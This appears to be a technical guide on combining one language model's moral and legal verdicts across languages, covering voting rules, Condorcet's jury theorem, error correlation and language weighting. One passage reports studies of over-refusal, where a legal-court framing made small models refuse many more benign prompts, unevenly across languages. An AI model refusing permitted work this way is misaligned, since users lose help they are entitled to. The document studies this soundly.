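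The two readings disagreed 3.3% of the time after a plain question such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and 31.3% of the time after a negative question such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" Languages differ in how they answer negative questions. In Japanese, *hai* ("yes") can confirm the negative, while German has *doch* and French has *si* for rejecting it. An audit found the reading of the whole sentence correct in at least 93% of the conflicts after negative questions.

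Avoiding negative questions removes most of this problem but leaves a second one. After plain questions, every model in every language leaned towards "no". The lean was large enough that the share of replies calling an act wrong differed by about 22 percentage points between "Was it wrong?" and "Was it right?". Huang and colleagues cancel it by asking both and averaging:

$$s = \frac{q_{\text{wrong}} + q_{\text{right}}}{2}$$

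Here $q_{\text{wrong}}$ is the share of clear replies that call the act wrong when the question uses the word "wrong", and $q_{\text{right}}$ is the share that call it wrong when the question uses the word "right".

They also tried lettered options that each state a full proposition, such as "A: what he did was wrong". The models' choices agreed well with their free answers, but the models slightly favoured the second option and the option containing the word used in the question. So the developer should also swap the order of the options. Two wordings and two orders make four prompts per language. With ten samples of each prompt in seven languages, a single question takes 280 runs.

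### Count the votes

The cross-lingual self-consistent prompting of Qin and colleagues (2023) gives each language one vote and returns the most common answer:

$$\hat{F} = \arg\max_{f} \sum_{t=1}^{|L|} \mathbb{1}(F_t = f)$$

$L$ is the set of languages, $F_t$ is the model's final answer when it works in language $t$, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if that answer is $f$ and 0 otherwise. The winner $\hat{F}$ is the answer with the highest total. For each language, the model restates the problem in that language in one turn and solves it in the next. Merging the two turns into one lowered accuracy by 10.4% on average.

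On MGSM, a set of translated school maths problems, GPT-3.5 averaged 76.7% with the vote and 70.6% with the same two turns and a single line of reasoning. In one language, Telugu, the vote did worse than translating the question into English and answering once (52.0% against 58.0%). On XCOPA, a commonsense test with two options per question, the vote raised accuracy from 85.3% to 92.7%, against 97.6% for humans. Voting helped even with only two options because most languages were usually right, which nobody can assume about moral or legal verdicts.

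These results are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-3.5 is several generations old. The rule itself is still the usual starting point.

The main alternative to giving each language one vote is to pool the samples from all languages and return the most common verdict. Pooling uses more of the data, because a language that splits six to four counts for less than one that splits ten to zero. But a language with many refusals can lose influence unnoticed, while one vote per language keeps each language's influence equal.

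A third approach asks a language model to choose from all the answers. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), which deals with factual questions, tries one prompt that asks for the majority answer and another that warns that the majority may be wrong, because some knowledge is more common in certain languages. The warning makes sense for a question about German inheritance law, where the answer in German may be the best informed. But letting the model choose replaces a count that anyone can check with another judgement by the model, which the language of the final prompt may also bias.

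### Handle missing verdicts and ties

A verdict can be missing because the model refused, the software could not read the answer, or the request failed. Most studies drop such cases. Li and colleagues did, and lost about a tenth of the Reddit dilemmas under some conditions.

Dropping refusals from the vote is safe only if they are spread evenly across languages, and they often aren't. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss ballot questions to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Among the questions it answered, Mistral's model voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, but it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. If those refusals counted as "no", the Romansh figure would fall to about 48%.

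Refusals also depend on how the prompt is framed. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on prompts meant to expose needless refusals. Adding a supreme-court context before prompts about violence raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 15% to 40% in French and from 13% to 54% in German. So a legal assistant's system prompt could make it lose more votes in one language than in another.

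Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, use a rule that handles both problems. They ask multiple-choice questions about everyday culture in eight languages and accept the most common answer if it appears in at least two languages and no other answer ties with it. Otherwise they declare no consensus. They exclude invalid answers from the vote, but when measuring agreement they penalise each one by counting it as a separate answer that matches nothing.

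Counting unreadable answers as mismatches can greatly lower the agreement rate. If a model gives the same answer in five of eight languages and unreadable answers in the other three, dropping those three gives an agreement rate of 100%, while counting them as mismatches gives 10 matching pairs out of 28, or 36%.

The rule is also lenient because two languages out of eight can decide the verdict if the other six all give different answers. This is less likely with only two or three verdict options, unless most of the answers are missing. A developer can guard against it by requiring a minimum number of valid languages, such as five out of seven. The safest choice for a tie is to issue no verdict. Breaking the tie with the English answer gives English a second vote, and rerunning until the tie breaks keeps only the runs that happened to break it.

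### One question in seven languages

Suppose the developer asks about the brick ten times in each of seven languages and counts how many answers open with "yes" and how many with "no". A hedge is an answer that avoids a verdict, such as "it depends" with no mention of what it depends on. The numbers are invented.

| Language | Not permitted | Permitted | Hedge | Missing | Verdict without hedges | Verdict with hedges as votes |
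|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | not permitted | not permitted |
| Spanish | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 | not permitted | not permitted |
| French | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 | not permitted | it depends |
| Chinese | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 | not permitted | it depends |
| Hindi | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | permitted | it depends |
| Swahili | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | permitted | permitted |
| Japanese | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | permitted | permitted |
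| All samples | 28 | 18 | 22 | 2 | | |

The same 70 answers lead to three different outcomes:

| Rule | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most votes wins), hedges left out | 4 not permitted, 3 permitted | Not permitted |
| Two-thirds of the languages, hedges left out | 4 of 7, with 5 needed | No verdict issued |
| Plurality, hedges count as votes | 3 it depends, 2 not permitted, 2 permitted | It depends |

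Pooling the samples changes the result again. With hedges counted, "it depends" won the count by language, but "not permitted" leads it by 28 to 22 in the pooled samples.

One reason to leave hedges out is that the user asked for a verdict, and the model gave one in most languages. But the French verdict then rests on five of the ten answers, and the Chinese verdict on four. Counting hedges keeps that uncertainty in the result, though it also rewards a model for avoiding hard questions. Here, the answer would be "it depends" for an act that people in almost every country condemn. On an unsettled point of law, however, "no verdict" answers have to count.

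Suppose a developer checks the Japanese prompt and finds that the translator produced a negative question, "Was it not permissible?". The seven answers that opened with *hai* meant that it was not permissible, but the software counted them as "permitted". Japanese then has seven answers for "not permitted" and two for "permitted". Without hedges, the vote becomes five to two, which passes the two-thirds threshold. With hedges counted as votes, "not permitted" and "it depends" now tie at three languages each. One badly translated prompt therefore changes the result under two of the three rules.

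### Set a threshold for issuing a verdict

With so few votes, a two-thirds majority often arises by chance. If the verdict in each of seven languages were a coin toss between two options, at least five would agree 45% of the time, at least six 12.5%, and all seven 1.6%. Answers from one model also tend to share the same errors, which makes large majorities even more common, whether or not they are right.

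Raising the threshold reduces wrong verdicts but leaves more users without a verdict. On legal questions with fixed answers, a developer can choose the threshold by having a lawyer answer a few hundred and comparing how often the majority was right at four to three, five to two, six to one and unanimity. If unanimous votes are right no more often than narrow ones, the size of the majority is useless as a measure of confidence. Moral questions rarely have an answer key. Without one, the threshold only controls how much disagreement the developer hides, so it is better to set it high and tell users that the answers differed when the vote falls short.

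### Tests on moral and legal questions

No published test appears to take a majority vote across one model's answers to moral or legal questions in different languages and check the result against an outside standard. In the closest studies, Li, Farid and Huang and their colleagues compare moral verdicts across languages without voting on them. Resck and colleagues use voting on cultural questions that have no right answer, and they use the result to train a model.

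*LEXam* (2025), a collection of 340 law exams, allows tests in more than one language. It reports that the models used as graders were consistent between English and German, but this finding covers only the grading, not the exam answers. Ioannou and colleagues found that the smaller Llama and Gemini models they tried often scored below 50% on legal reasoning tests such as *LEXam*, compared with over 70% on a general language task.

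Some evidence supports voting on legal questions when the voters are different models. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a statute supports a given statement. A vote among three prompts to the same model scored 87.2%, while a vote among models from different families scored 91.9%. Pairs of models from different families disagreed on 17.5% of questions, compared with 11.4% for pairs from the same family. The researchers chose the best five-model combination using the same validation questions they scored it on, which inflates that result, but a plain vote of nine also scored 91.9%. A vote across languages uses only one model, so it may be closer to the same-model vote, which scored lower.

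Fu and Liu's study is sometimes useful as a warning but gives voting little support. Its abstract reports an average kappa of about 0.3, but the values in its main results average 0.24 for yes/no judgements and 0.17 for grades. Agreement with English depended heavily on the language. On question answering, kappa between English and either Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On maths, one model's verdicts in Telugu and English had a kappa of 0.002, which is no better than chance. Including such a language in a vote is likely to add noise.

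They also propose a vote as a remedy, but it is among three open models (Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya-Expanse), taken separately for each item in each language. The majority's verdicts were more consistent across languages than the least consistent model's in eight of ten comparisons, but more consistent than the most consistent model's in only two. They use the least consistent model as their baseline because a developer might pick it without knowing. That is reasonable, but a developer who can measure consistency would usually do better to use the most consistent model. The researchers report no accuracy for the vote, so its verdicts could have become more consistent without becoming more correct.

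A vote may change few of the strongest models' answers. In the Swiss study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the ballot questions and Anthropic's Claude on 93.8%, while Mistral's model did so on 50%. These questions all concern one country, so the place can't explain the differences. If the same pattern holds for other normative questions, voting will matter mostly for weaker models, whose verdicts are also a poorer basis for a majority vote.

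*CrossLex* (2026) makes it possible to test majority voting directly in law. It contains 6,149 questions with professionally validated answers on 55 legal issues, each covered under Chinese, Californian and German law. A researcher could ask each question in several languages, naming the place whose law applies, and compare the majority answer with both the validated answer and the answer from the best single language. For moral questions, the nearest equivalent would be to compare the majority answer with the judgements of a named group of people, such as the native speakers in UniMoral. That would measure whether voting brings a model closer to the group's judgements, but a separate argument would be needed to show that those judgements are right.

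## Estimate how many independent votes the languages supply

A five-to-two majority means little until the developer knows how often the seven languages make the same errors. The vote corrects most mistakes if each language goes wrong on different questions, but if they all go wrong on the same ones, it gives the same answers as a single language and takes seven times the compute.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

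The usual argument for trusting a majority goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in a 1785 essay on majority decisions. Suppose an odd number of voters, $n$, choose between two options. One option is right, and each voter picks it with probability $p$. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

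Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum runs over every $k$ large enough to form a majority. If 11 voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such voters it is right about 98% of the time.

The theorem has two conditions. Each voter must be right more than half the time, because below that point a majority is wrong more often than a single voter. If eleven voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only about 25% of the time. The votes must also be independent given the truth, meaning that once the right answer is known, learning that one voter got it wrong doesn't change the probability that another did. Independent voters can still agree often, because most of them are right.

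A vote that includes "no verdict" has three options, so a voter no longer needs to be right more than half the time. Christian List and Robert Goodin's *Epistemic Democracy* (2001) extended the theorem to plurality voting with any number of options. In their version, each voter must be more likely to pick the right option than any particular wrong one. But if 45% of votes are right and 87% of the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, that answer gets 48% and wins.

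Such a case is realistic. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law, each with four options. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. All the questions were in Spanish, so the experiment tested a vote among models rather than among languages, but it is one of the few measurements of shared errors on legal questions.

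### Why eleven languages are not eleven voters

A model asked a question in 11 languages produces all 11 answers with the same weights (the numbers adjusted in training), which it learned from one body of text. If that text describes a repealed statute as current law, the model can repeat the mistake in Finnish without having read a Finnish page about it. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of preferred answers, and any bias they introduce can spread to every language. The translations of the question also come from one original, so an ambiguity in it can carry over into all of them.

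*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025) looks for signs of this sharing inside models. It converts the intermediate states of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models into probabilities over answers, then checks whether these are closer to the answer's wording in English or in the language of the question. In the smaller models, the middle layers were closer to English whatever the language of the question. In the larger models, they moved towards the question's language. So the smaller models do much of their processing in a common representation, and a mistake made there would affect every language.

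*A Model of Jury Decisions where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows how such sharing limits the theorem. If jurors learn about the truth only through the same evidence, adding jurors makes the jury better at judging what that evidence points to, but the jury can't be right more often than the evidence points to the truth. When one model is asked in many languages, its training data plays the part of the evidence.

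Suppose that on 35% of questions something in the training makes the model wrong in every language. On the other 65%, each language is right with probability 12/13, independently of the others. Each language is then right on 60% of all questions ($0.65 \times 12/13$), as in the example of 11 independent voters.

| Languages | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right with the shared cause |
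|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 63.9% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 65.0% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 65.0% |

Voting across three languages achieves most of the gain. By that point the vote has corrected nearly all the scattered errors, and it cannot change the answers to the 35% of questions on which all the languages agree. Those answers also look the most reliable because they are unanimous.

### The effective number of votes

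The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would give as much information as the actual, correlated votes. The formula comes from survey sampling, where interviewing ten people in one household reveals less about a town than interviewing one person in each of ten households.

To derive it, let $Y_i$ be 1 if language $i$ gets a question right and 0 if it doesn't. Each $Y_i$ has variance $p(1-p)$. Let $r$ be the average correlation between two languages' errors, which is the same as the correlation between their correct answers. The variance of the share of languages that are right is the sum of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, divided by $n^2$. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes this out:

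$$\text{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big[n\,p(1-p) + n(n-1)\,r\,p(1-p)\Big] = p(1-p)\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

Independent votes would have a variance of $p(1-p)$ divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If the correlation $r$ is zero, 11 languages count as 11 independent votes, and if $r$ is one, they count as a single vote. In between, adding languages brings the total closer to $1/r$ but never past it. At a correlation of 0.1, the total can't exceed ten independent votes, however many languages are added.

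For votes with a shared cause, *Odds Law* (2026) gives the correlation as the variance of the voters' accuracy across situations, divided by $p(1-p)$. In the example, accuracy is 0 on 35% of questions and 12/13 on the rest, so its variance is $0.65 \times (12/13)^2 - 0.6^2$, about 0.194. Dividing by $0.6 \times 0.4$ gives an $r$ of about 0.81. Eleven languages therefore count as $11/(1 + 10 \times 0.81)$, about 1.2 votes, and a thousand would count as no more than 1.24.

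These figures describe how much the share of correct votes varies and only approximate how often the majority is right. In the example, the majority was right 65% of the time, which matches three independent voters with 60% accuracy rather than 1.2 such voters. The formula also uses a single average correlation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that the ceiling of $1/r$ holds when every pair of voters is equally correlated and isn't a general limit. Languages probably don't meet that condition, since Spanish and Portuguese may share more errors than Spanish and Thai do.

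The average correlation also doesn't show where the shared errors fall. For example, a model might be right 95% of the time in every language on easy questions and 55% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each and no other link between languages. Its $r$ is about 0.21, so the formula puts the ceiling at 4.7 votes. Yet a large enough vote would get nearly every question right, because each language is right more than half the time even on the hard ones. *Odds Law* proves in general that shared causes permanently limit the vote's accuracy only if they push the voters below one half on some questions. Otherwise they just slow the improvement, though with 11 languages the vote in this example is still right only about 82% of the time.

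### Estimate the correlation

With labelled questions, a developer can measure $r$ directly. The questions should resemble the ones users will ask, which for a legal assistant means fixed questions that name the place, with answers that a lawyer has checked. The developer asks each question in every language and records only whether the verdict was right. Suppose English and Hindi give these results on 200 questions:

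| | Hindi right | Hindi wrong |
|---|---|---|
| English right | 108 | 32 |
| English wrong | 12 | 48 |

English is wrong on 60 questions and Hindi on 80. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 24, but they are both wrong on 48. The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to yes/no data, multiplies the two counts on the diagonal, subtracts the product of the other two, and divides by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

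$$\phi = \frac{108 \times 48 - 32 \times 12}{\sqrt{140 \times 60 \times 120 \times 80}} \approx 0.53$$

Averaging phi over every pair of languages gives $r$. Accuracy scores can't replace this step, because two languages that are each right 60% of the time may share all their errors or, as Resck and colleagues note, fail on entirely different questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the method to a panel of nine models and found that the estimate stabilized after about 200 questions. He recommends treating a panel's results with caution if its effective number of votes is less than half the actual number. As a check that doesn't assume equal correlations, he divided the number of voters by the largest eigenvalue of the table of pairwise correlations, which is large when many voters err together. The two methods gave 2.16 and 2.18 votes, but their results might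 differ more for a group of languages that includes close relatives.

The correlation may also depend on which verdict is right. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) modelled votes from 28 language models on four tasks and let the correlation differ between cases that deserved approval and cases that didn't. If a model tends to say "permitted", most of the errors it shares across languages will be on acts that the law forbids. Calculating $r$ separately for questions whose right answer is "permitted" and those whose right answer is "not permitted" would show this. If the shared errors are mainly on forbidden acts, a developer might require a larger majority before the AI tells a user that something is allowed.

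A developer who has labels can also skip the formula and count how often the majority is right. The effective number of votes still helps in deciding whether to add more languages and how much weight to give a unanimous verdict.

### Why the estimate may not carry over to moral questions

An estimate from legal questions mostly reflects missing or outdated knowledge, but errors on moral questions can have other causes. A leaning from fine-tuning might affect every language at once and raise the correlation. The leniency that Li and colleagues found on Chinese dilemmas may be such a leaning. Misreadings, like the one in the Arabic answer about the overworked trainer, are often specific to one language and would lower the correlation.

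Without labels, the developer can measure only how often the languages agree. In the shared-cause example, any two languages give the same verdict 91% of the time, even though each is right only 60% of the time. Independent voters who were each right 95% of the time would also agree 91% of the time. A vote of 11 would be right on 65% of questions in the shared-cause example and on nearly every question with the independent voters. The developer could not tell these two cases apart from the agreement rate alone.

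The agreement rate limits how much voting across languages can change the answers. For a model as consistent as GPT-5.4 was on the Swiss ballot questions in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, four languages supply little more than one vote, whatever the right answers are.

### Measured correlations between models and between languages

The largest study compares different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models answering four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on a second set, most of whose questions had ten options, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and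 so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

This measure doesn't work for a yes/no verdict, because two voters who are both wrong must have given the same wrong answer. The phi coefficient, which Kohli used, avoids the problem. His nine models came from seven families and judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average phi was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent votes. The panel scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

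Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average phi to 0.46. Fu and Liu found that explanations can make verdicts steadier, but developers who ask for an explanation with each verdict may also get more shared errors.

Repeated answers from one model make an even worse panel. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* measured the errors small models made in rough numerical estimates.

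On the four data sets in that 2026 paper, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at between 0.73 and 0.91, and those of answers from two different models at between 0.37 and 0.60. At the same-model correlations, 11 answers count as between 1.1 and 1.3 independent votes. Once the researchers subtracted the average error on each question, the remaining differences between answers from the same model were almost uncorrelated. So repeated answers resemble the shared-cause example, because they share an error on each question and vary randomly around it.

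Asking in different languages changes more than the random draw, so one would expect correlations below that range. Lim and colleagues come closest to measuring this for one model. They calculated how often a wrong answer in one language was also given in another. For Qwen 2.5 3B, a small 2024 model, this happened 44% of the time on translated exam questions with four options. The rate would have been about 17% if its errors had been independent across languages and spread evenly over the wrong options.

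They also report how often a right answer in one language was right in another. If we assume all the languages are equally accurate, these rates give a rough $r$ of 0.35 on the exam questions and 0.17 on reading comprehension. The second figure may be low partly because the test covers 122 languages, and a model that small probably guesses in many of them.

Fu and Liu's data allow a similar estimate for larger models. Because the right verdict in their tests was always "correct", kappa across languages can serve as a proxy for the correlation of errors. Their question-answering task used 11 languages.

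| Voters | Error correlation | Effective votes from 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-cause example | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| Different models, language inference | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o across languages, judging answers | 0.37 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B across languages, exam questions | 0.35 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B across languages, reading | 0.17 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.3 across languages, judging answers | 0.07 | 6.3 |

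The shared-cause example is therefore more pessimistic than any measurement across languages so far, but in most of the measured cases 11 languages are still worth only two to four independent votes. Llama 3.3 has the most independent votes because it is the least consistent of the five models on this task. If a developer picks the most self-consistent model, voting across languages may add little. None of these measurements involves a moral or legal question, and all the models in the table are from 2025 or earlier.

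Other results support the view that languages share many but not all errors. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, put hard science questions to Qwen 2.5 72B in 17 languages. At least one of four randomly chosen languages gave the right answer on 70.0% of questions, compared with 65.9% for four repeated answers in English. The average accuracy of a single language was 41.5%, so four languages with independent errors would have reached about 88%. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, reports that even for the best models, fewer than half of the questions answered correctly overlap between languages. This suggests that a model can draw on partly different knowledge in different languages, which could matter for questions about local law.

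Some of the disagreement is random noise, which voting can reduce. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) attributes much of the accuracy gap between languages on knowledge questions to answers varying more in the weaker language, and narrows the gap by combining several responses.

On yes/no questions, the "at least one language was right" score can be high even when a majority vote does badly. If two languages disagree, one of them must be right, so the score rises with any disagreement, including random guessing. Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, report that this score kept rising as they added languages on XCOPA, a commonsense test on which their models gave yes/no judgements. But majority voting by Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.0% on XCOPA, about what random guessing would score, against 58.6% for the model without voting. Voting also did much worse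 on one other test and about one point better on the remaining four.

Weaker languages seem to add new errors much more often than they correct old ones. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) tests models that grade exam answers. Moving from English to low-resource languages turned 10.5% of their judgements from right to wrong and only 1.4% from wrong to right. Some errors are also shared between languages, so comparing the languages cannot reveal them. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in seven languages. In one filtered set of 11,401 cases in which two languages gave the same answer, that answer was wrong in 225, or about 2%. Because of the filtering, this shouldn't be taken as a rate for ordinary questions.

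### What "right" means for a moral verdict

On a fixed legal question, a vote among languages is evidence about what the law is. The jury theorem applies to moral questions only if they also have right answers, because $p$ and $r$ are both defined in terms of errors.

The epistemic view of voting holds that there is a right verdict that doesn't depend on how anybody votes, and that each vote is a fallible judgement about it. Joshua Cohen (1986) set out this view of democracy in *An Epistemic Conception of Democracy*. One objection is that nobody can look up the right moral verdict. Defenders of the view can answer that the theorem requires that a right verdict exists, not that anyone can check it, and that people already treat some moral views, such as the defence of slavery, as mistakes.

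That answer protects the theory but gives little help to a developer, who needs to know whether the model is right more than half the time. Slavery is also an awkward example for the defenders, because majorities once accepted it. If most of the text a model learned from contains the same moral mistake, every extra language makes the wrong verdict more certain.

The developer can instead define "right" as the judgement of a named group of people. Accuracy and correlation can then be measured, and the vote becomes a prediction of what that group would say. Farid and colleagues scored models this way against native speakers, and the match was so poor in Hindi that Hindi may fail the theorem's first condition. This definition has a problem when Hindi and English speakers judge a dilemma differently, because the same verdict is right by one group's standard and wrong by the other's. Kohli warns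 that even within one group, the majority label on a divisive question may reflect a preference rather than a correct answer. A model that sides with 45% of the annotators is then marked wrong, just like one that misread the story.

The procedural reading doesn't require a right answer. In *Law and Disagreement*, Jeremy Waldron (1999) defends majority decision as a way of respecting people who disagree, because it gives each person's view equal weight. Correlated votes are not a problem on this reading. If eight of eleven neighbours hold the same view because they read the same newspaper, each is still entitled to a vote.

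That entitlement belongs to people, and no Hindi speaker casts the model's Hindi vote. Giving each language one vote would also give Romansh, which has tens of thousands of speakers, the same weight as Chinese. To argue that the model represents speakers indirectly because it learned from their writing, a developer would have to show that its answers match the speakers' views and weight the languages by population. A developer with the survey data to do that could report the survey results without using the model.

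A more modest procedural argument is that people who ask the same question deserve the same answer, whatever language they use. That is a good reason to give one verdict, but not to choose the majority's, since always returning the Spanish verdict would treat users just as equally. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund similarly argues that a coin flip would do for elections if fairness were all that mattered. To prefer the majority verdict, a developer has to believe that it is more likely to be right, and the jury theorem supports that belief only if its two conditions hold. A few hundred labelled examples can test both conditions for a legal question, but for a moral question the developer first has to say whose judgement the verdict is supposed to match.

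## Set the weight of each language

A majority vote counts every language equally, even if the model reads one of them far better than another. A developer can instead multiply each language's vote by a weight and return the verdict with the largest total:

$$\hat{F} = \arg\max_{f} \sum_{t=1}^{|L|} w_t\,\mathbb{1}(F_t = f)$$

$w_t$ is the weight of language $t$. Setting every weight to 1 gives the equal vote that Qin and colleagues used. In the paternity-test example, the most common verdict was "not permitted" in English, Spanish and Hindi, and "permitted" in Swahili and Chinese. Five weighting schemes give different totals for these verdicts.

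| Scheme | What it assumes | Whom it favours | Not permitted : permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | Every language is equally likely to be right | Languages the model reads badly, and families with several members in the vote | 3 : 2 |
| Native speakers | Answers in a language reflect its speakers' views | Speakers of the largest languages | About 1.2 : 1.3 billion |
| Measured accuracy | The test questions resemble the new ones | Languages with the most training text | 1.79 : 0.40, if English is right 80% of the time and the rest 55% |
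| Steadiness | The model wavers more when it is wrong | Languages in which the model repeats itself | 0.84 : 0.31 |
| Anchor language | One language is the best guide every time | Users of the anchor language | 1 : 0 with English, 0 : 1 with Chinese |

Wang and colleagues defend giving each language an equal vote. They argue that training every language to match English would waste what the model can recall only in other languages, and in their tests the majority answer was slightly more accurate than the answers in English, Chinese or French alone. *AutoCAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) objects to treating all languages alike. The result of an equal vote also depends heavily on which languages are included. Adding Portuguese and Italian to a vote that already includes Spanish gives three votes to languages that probably share many errors.

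If languages are weighted by their number of speakers, the result depends on who counts as a speaker. Common estimates put the native speakers of all varieties of Chinese at about 1.3 billion, slightly more than those of English, Spanish and Hindi together, so "permitted" wins. If second-language speakers count too, English alone has about 1.5 billion and "not permitted" wins. Weighting by speakers also assumes that the Chinese answers reflect what Chinese speakers think, but the studies by Farid, Jin and their colleagues give little reason to believe this. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) sorts cultures by region instead of language and works only in English, because languages and cultures don't always coincide.

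### Steadiness as a weight

One way to weight languages by steadiness is to give each one a weight of one minus its entropy. In the example, English gets 0.53, Spanish and Chinese 0.28 each, and Hindi and Swahili 0.03 each. Some evidence suggests that models waver more when they are wrong. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the entropy of Qwen 2.5 14B's answers to general-knowledge questions averaged 0.41 on questions the model got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong.

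A developer can also weight answers by how confident the model says it is. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), a small OpenAI model answered each prompt 16 times on eight classification tasks and rated its own confidence. Weighting the answers by those ratings worked better than a simple majority vote, and ratings from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels. The paper presents this as an illustration and advises checking the method on the intended task first.

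The same confidence rating can mean different things in different languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested four measures of confidence on translated maths problems, and for three of them the gap between confidence and accuracy varied widely by language. The fourth, which asks the model in English whether its answer is correct, had a similar gap in every language. The paper suggests that the model was mostly responding to the English question, so the measure hid the differences between languages.

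A model may also give steady answers in a language because it doesn't understand it. If it can't follow a Hindi story, it may answer "yes" every time, as some models in Farid and colleagues' tests may have done. Its Hindi answers then have zero entropy, so Hindi gets the largest possible weight.

*Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (2025) combines several models and gives more weight to those that are confident and agree with the rest. Applied to languages, that rule would give less weight to a language whose speakers have a norm of their own, even if the model reported the norm correctly.

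Zhang and colleagues let the model assign a weight to its reasoning in each language, so the developer doesn't have to set the weights. *AdaMCoT* (2025) has GPT-4o score each candidate answer from 0 to 10 on qualities such as factual accuracy, then keeps the highest-scoring one. But Gao and colleagues found that models acting as judges tend to prefer answers in high-resource languages even when those answers are wrong. Model-assigned weights may therefore bring back the bias that the vote was supposed to reduce.

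### The best weights for independent voters

When the voters' accuracies are known and their errors are independent, there is a best set of weights. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved this in 1982, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) restates the result:

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that voter $i$ is right. The formula comes from how much each vote should change the odds. If English is right 80% of the time, it gives "not permitted" four times as often when that verdict is right as when it is wrong, so an English vote multiplies the odds of the verdict it supports by four. If the votes are independent, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The rule then picks the verdict that makes the observed votes more likely, assuming both verdicts were equally likely beforehand and each language is equally accurate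 whichever verdict is right.

Suppose answers in English are right 80% of the time and answers in each of five other languages are right 55% of the time. English gets a weight of $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ (natural log), and the others get $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$ each, or 1.00 together. English therefore outvotes the other five even when they all agree. Seven such languages would have to agree against English to overrule it.

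The rule returns the English verdict every time, so running the other five languages uses extra compute without changing the result. The rule is right 80% of the time, while an equal vote among the six languages, with ties settled by a coin toss, would be right only 67% of the time.

*Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that when two voters are each right more than half the time, the best rule is to follow the stronger one. With only two languages, the stronger one therefore becomes an anchor language. Weaker languages become useful when several strong ones can disagree. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) gives an example with weights of 1/3 for each of two better voters and 1/9 for each of three weaker ones. If the better two are each right 90% of the time and the others 60%, these weights produce the right verdict 92.7% of the time, compared with 90% for one of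 the better voters alone and 87.7% for an equal vote.

*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes that each voter's weight depends only on that voter's own accuracy. A voter who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, so the rule counts that vote in reverse. A language that is right 20% of the time would get −1.39. Accuracy that low on yes/no questions probably comes from a fault such as misreading the Japanese *hai*, so the developer should look for the fault before using the weight.

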